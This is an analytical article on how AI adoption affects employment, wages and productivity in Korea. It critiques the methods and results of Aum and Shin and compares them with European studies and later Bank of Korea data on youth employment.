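Pay can rise even when the labor share falls. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share. If output per hour is $100 and the labor share is 60 percent, the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $110 and lowers the labor share to 57 percent, the wage rises to $62.70.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the usual case in rich countries. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual labor share is above this level in the United States and eleven other countries, so automation that lowers it would raise average wages. For the United States, they estimate that a one percent fall in the labor share raises wages by 2.4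 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates are fragile. When the elasticity between capital and labor is one, the formula for the percentage wage gain from a one percent fall in the labor share multiplies the labor share by the natural logarithm of capital per hour, then subtracts one. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars lowers the logarithm by 6.9, enough to turn the estimated US gain into a loss. The point that wages can rise while the labor share falls does not depend on these estimates.

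Autor and Kausik also say that their result does not apply when market power causes the fall in the labor share, in which case they expect wages to fall. This exception matters for Korea, which is not among their twelve countries, because Aum and Shin attribute about half of software's effect there to higher markups. But in Aum and Shin's model, markups rise because software reduces costs, and companies that become more productive charge lower prices even as their markups grow. Korean workers could therefore have gained from cheaper software while receiving a smaller share of income.

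## What did he find about AI and employment in Korea?

Between 2017 and 2019, employment did worse in the parts of Korea whose industries were adopting AI fastest. Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, estimate that most of the negative effect was in services outside information technology, and that women accounted for about 60 percent of it. The first version, a February 2025 working paper, also reported that AI hurt college-educated workers and helped less educated ones, but the version published two months later did not include that result.

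### How the study works

Aum and Shin combined three Korean surveys. The Regional Employment Survey covers employment by sex, age and education in each city, county and district. The Survey of Business Activities covers all companies with at least 50 regular employees and at least 300 million won (about $200,000) in capital. Since 2017 it has recorded whether they use AI, big data or the Internet of Things (networked devices that collect and exchange data). A third survey counts technical workers and vacancies by occupation. Aum and Shin used data only up to 2019 so that the pandemic would not affect their results.

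The adoption figures exist only for national industries, so Aum and Shin estimated each region's exposure with a shift-share design, the method they had also used in their software research:

DTᵣₜ = Σₙ λᵣₙ · ΔTₙₜ

Here λᵣₙ is industry *n*'s share of employment in region *r* in 2016, and ΔTₙₜ is the change in that industry's national adoption rate in year *t*. Suppose AI adoption rises by 4 percentage points in finance and by 1 point in restaurants. A region with 30 percent of its jobs in finance and 70 percent in restaurants then has an exposure of 1.9, while a region with a 10–90 split has an exposure of 1.3.

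The regression relates exposure to employment:

Δyᵣₜ = β · DTᵣₜ + Xᵣₜ′γ + αᵣ + δₜ + εᵣₜ

Δyᵣₜ is the change in the percentage of the region's population with a job, and β is the effect of exposure on that change. Xᵣₜ is the region's mix of ages, sexes, education levels and industries. αᵣ removes each region's average change over the period, δₜ removes anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and εᵣₜ is what remains unexplained.

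Because δₜ removes national changes, β measures only whether employment fell in exposed regions relative to other regions. If AI had created or destroyed jobs evenly across Korea, this method would not detect it.

### The estimates for AI

| Employment of | Effect of AI | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.197 | 0.115 |
| Women | −0.121 | 0.046 |
| Men | −0.075 | 0.083 |
| People aged 25 to 49 | −0.161 | 0.091 |
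| People aged 50 and over | +0.032 | 0.086 |
| Manufacturing workers | +0.010 | 0.040 |
| IT services workers | +0.026 | 0.027 |
| Non-IT services workers | −0.223 | 0.091 |

The figures for women and men add up to the total, apart from rounding, so each is the group's contribution to the overall employment rate, not the change in the group's own rate. Aum and Shin do not state the unit of the adoption rate. If it is percentage points, one more point of exposure lowers the share of the population in work by about 0.2 points, and the first region in the example would lose about 0.12 points relative to the second.

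The losses for women and in non-IT services are fairly clear, but the estimated total loss is less than about twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI hurt women more than men is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates for women and men differ by only 0.046, well within the margin of error for men alone. The gap is wider within non-IT services, where the estimate is −0.158 (standard error 0.057) for women and −0.065 (0.064) for men.

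The estimated effect of big data on total employment was −0.159, slightly smaller than that of AI but more precisely estimated, with a standard error of 0.050. The estimate for IoT was −0.074, with a standard error of 0.041.

Aum and Shin contrast these results with the effects of earlier computers and robots, which mainly displaced low-skill men in manufacturing. They do not test why AI would be different. In theory, employment in an occupation falls when it is easier to replace workers with technology within a task than to replace that task with other tasks. They suggest that this applies to mental work that is fairly easy to digitize, such as that of clinical laboratory technicians and proofreaders. Both occupations employ many women.

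Their own occupation figures do not fit this suggestion very well. In non-IT services, the clearest decline was in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and other simple manual work, while professionals and technicians saw no significant change.

### Fewer IT professionals, more vacancies

In IT services, AI had an estimated effect of −2.629 (standard error 0.940) on professionals and technicians. Vacancies for information and communications technology (ICT) professionals in the same industry rose, with an estimate of +0.220 (0.094). Aum and Shin conclude that employers needed fewer of their existing professionals and were looking for people with newer skills.

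These two numbers are in different units. The working paper labels both as percentages of the population, but the first cannot be, because it is about a hundred times the effect on all IT services employment. The effects on the eight occupations also sum to zero within the industry, as changes in each occupation's share of the industry's jobs would. (In non-IT services they sum to zero only if the 0.412 printed for machine operators is a misprint for 0.142, which would also fit its standard error better.) So the first estimate probably means that professionals and technicians became a smaller share of the IT services workforce. Their number probably fell too, because total employment in IT services hardly changed.

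The vacancy figure is a percentage of the population, measured across provinces and major cities instead of small districts. It may have a simpler explanation than demand for new skills, since vacancies also rise when more people quit or employers struggle to fill posts. The survey classifies openings by occupation and education, which provides little information about the particular skills employers want. AI had no significant effect on total vacancies in IT services (0.135, standard error 0.139) or on those for people with a bachelor's degree (0.174, standard error 0.130). Aum and Shin recommend that governments and companies support retraining, which may be good advice, but their vacancy data support it only weakly.

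### Why the two versions disagree about education

In the working paper, AI lowered employment among people with at least some college by 2.025 points (standard error 0.512) and raised it among people with a high school education or less by 1.828 points (0.505). Big data and IoT showed the same pattern. Aum and Shin said this challenges the view that education protects workers from technology.

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a revised version in its *Review* under the same title, *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*. It covers cloud computing instead of IoT and reaches a different conclusion about education.

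| | February working paper | April *Review* article |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | AI, big data, IoT | AI, big data, cloud computing |
| AI and education | College-educated lose, less educated gain | No difference by education |
| Other technologies and education | College-educated lose, less educated gain | Less educated are hurt more |
| Women | Clear losses, especially in non-IT services | Same |
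| Professionals in IT services | "Employment" falls, vacancies rise | "Employment shares" fall, vacancies rise |

The abstract of the April article doesn't explain the change, but the February estimates suggest a possible reason. Each is about ten times as large as the effect on total employment, and they nearly cancel out. The same offset occurs whenever a young graduate replaces a retiring worker who never went to college, because the share of the population who are employed graduates rises, the share who are employed without a degree falls, and the number of jobs stays the same.

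Education levels have been rising throughout Korea. The regression removes the national rise and each region's average pace, and it controls for the region's education mix. But if education levels happened to rise more slowly in the places and years with the most AI exposure, and the controls did not fully capture this, the estimated effect of AI would include the difference.

The industry results make this more plausible. About half of the estimated loss for college-educated workers comes from manufacturing (−1.008), where less educated workers gained almost as much (+1.018) and total employment did not change. It is hard to see why AI would lead factories to replace college graduates with high school graduates one for one. The April result seems more credible and fits better with evidence from other rich countries. According to the OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market*, high-skilled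 workers in those countries have so far benefited most from AI, and low-skilled workers may lose out.

### How reliable is the design?

The biggest problem is the short period the data cover. The business survey began asking about these technologies in 2017, so the data up to 2019 contain only two observed year-to-year changes in adoption. Since the regression also removes each region's average, the estimates depend mostly on whether a region's employment did worse in the year when its exposure grew more. Anything else that hit exposed regions harder in one of those years could distort the estimates.

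Another possible explanation is Korea's minimum wage, which rose by about 16 percent in 2018 and 11 percent in 2019. A higher minimum wage could reduce employment in services, elementary occupations and jobs held by women, much the same areas where the estimated effect of AI appears. Aum and Shin control for industry mix and demographics, which may capture some of the minimum wage's effect, but they do not test it separately.

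Reverse causation is also possible. If a struggling industry cuts staff and buys AI to save money, adoption and job losses will occur together even if AI did not cause the losses. In their study of robots in the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo addressed this problem by using robot adoption in other countries, which American companies' troubles should not affect. Aum and Shin say they lacked the data to do the same for AI, so they write only that their estimates "may represent a causal relationship."

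The adoption rates also leave out companies with fewer than 50 employees. This probably matters most in non-IT services, which include many small shops and restaurants and have the largest estimated losses. If AI use at large retailers is a poor guide to AI use at small ones, the exposure measure is least accurate for the sector the main result comes from.

Companies often adopt AI, big data and related technologies together, but each regression includes only one of them. The AI estimate may therefore include some of the effect of big data, and vice versa.

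### Why did similar studies find job gains in Europe and the United States?

Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, also used a shift-share design but found the opposite overall result. They studied 320 regions in 32 European countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment rates rose by 0.913 percentage points more (standard error 0.139) in regions whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between regions. The gain was 0.626 points for women and 0.287 for men. A companion paper, *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies: Evidence from US Labor Markets*, also finds a net gain for the same years.

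Aum and Shin measured exposure using companies' own reports of adoption. Prytkova and colleagues instead grouped about 190,000 families of digital patents into 40 technologies and used a language model to score how closely each patent's text matched the official description of each industry. A high score means the technology could be useful in that industry, whether or not companies there have adopted it.

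The European headline figure also combines all 40 technologies, from 3D printing to payment systems. When Prytkova and colleagues estimated each technology's effect separately, controlling for the others, machine learning was among those that reduced employment. This result is the closest comparison with Aum and Shin's estimate for AI, which is also negative. The findings on skills differ, at least in the February version. In Europe, machine learning and similar technologies displaced low- and middle-skilled workers and increased demand for high-skilled ones.

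Some of the remaining difference may be due to the length of time over which each study measures change. The European study measures one change over seven years, long enough for new kinds of jobs to appear, while Aum and Shin measure year-to-year changes and describe their results as short-term.

The European study covers a longer period than the Korean one and includes a useful check that the Korean one lacks. Prytkova and colleagues tested whether exposure to the new technologies "predicted" employment changes in 2002–2009, before the technologies existed. It mostly didn't predict them, although high-skilled employment was already growing somewhat faster in the regions that later had high exposure. But their estimates use only ten broad sectors, dominated by a few large ones, which they calculate is equivalent to about six independent observations of technological change. They also recalculated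 exposure without European patents, to rule out influence from local labor markets, but this adds little because the two measures are almost identical (correlation about 0.99).

### What has happened in Korea since ChatGPT?

Aum and Shin's data end three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and cover a period when Korean companies used AI mostly for prediction and pattern recognition. By mid-2025, 63.5 percent of Korean workers used AI and 51.8 percent used it for their jobs, according to survey results cited in Oh and Han's *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (2025).

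Oh and Han, economists at the Bank of Korea, used national pension records to study jobs by age. Over three years, jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, with 208,000 of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, including 146,000 in those industries. Youth employment fell less where AI tends to support workers than where it can replace them. The effect on wages was unclear. Oh and Han argue that AI easily takes over the codified, routine tasks that companies give to beginners, while experienced workers rely more on social skills and on knowledge that is hard to write down.

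The Bank of Korea has since extended the count to June 2026. Young people lost 285,000 jobs in the four years to that month, 94 percent of them in AI-exposed sectors, according to IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). The annual pace is about the same as before. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* reports that young people's share of new hires has dropped below 30 percent and that more young employees are leaving their jobs. The trend is strongest in professional fields that require higher education.

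These are job counts, and Korea's young population is shrinking, so some of the decline would have happened without AI. Demography alone would not explain why nearly all of the decline was in exposed industries, unless most young people already worked in them. Other causes, such as a slump after the pandemic hiring boom in IT, could also have reduced jobs in the same industries.

Aum and Shin's estimates by age show a similar pattern, with losses among people under 50 and none among older workers, but they are imprecise, and the younger group runs from 25 to 49. The later data are better evidence that AI affects young and older workers differently, but they do little to confirm the finding about women.

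Traditional and generative AI may also affect workers differently. Bang Hyungjun of the Korea Labor Institute found that traditional AI had reduced employment in some occupations, while generative AI had contributed to wage growth, mainly for highly skilled workers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Drives Employment Growth in the Service Sector*. If so, Aum and Shin's results are a poor basis for predicting the effects of generative AI.

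### AI and productivity

This employment study is Aum's only research on AI. In November 2026, EconPapers listed no papers by him from 2026 and none by him on how AI affects economic growth. His most closely related other publication is a 2022 book chapter with Sunghoon Chung on how companies organize for digitalization.

Other economists have begun to use the same business survey to look for productivity gains from AI. In *AI Adoption, Regional Productivity, and Inflation*, Cyn-Young Park and Kwanho Shin (2026) measured the share of each industry's and region's output that came from companies using AI in 2019, then checked whether productivity grew faster in 2023 where that share was higher. (Kwanho Shin teaches at Korea University and is not Aum's co-author Yongseok Shin.) They found no evidence that it did. Labor productivity growth was 0.28 percentage points lower in industries where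 AI use was one standard deviation higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results for regions were also close to zero or insignificant.

Consumer prices rose slightly faster in regions where AI-using companies employed more people. Park and Shin suggest that AI-related investment and spending may raise demand before productivity improves. They have only one year of data after ChatGPT's release and stress that their method does not identify causes.

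In another study, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) surveyed workers and estimated that AI cuts working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half a week, with the largest savings for less skilled workers and heavy users. They calculate that productivity would rise by about 1 percent if people used all of the saved time productively. But according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*, they found that the saved time has not so far raised output.
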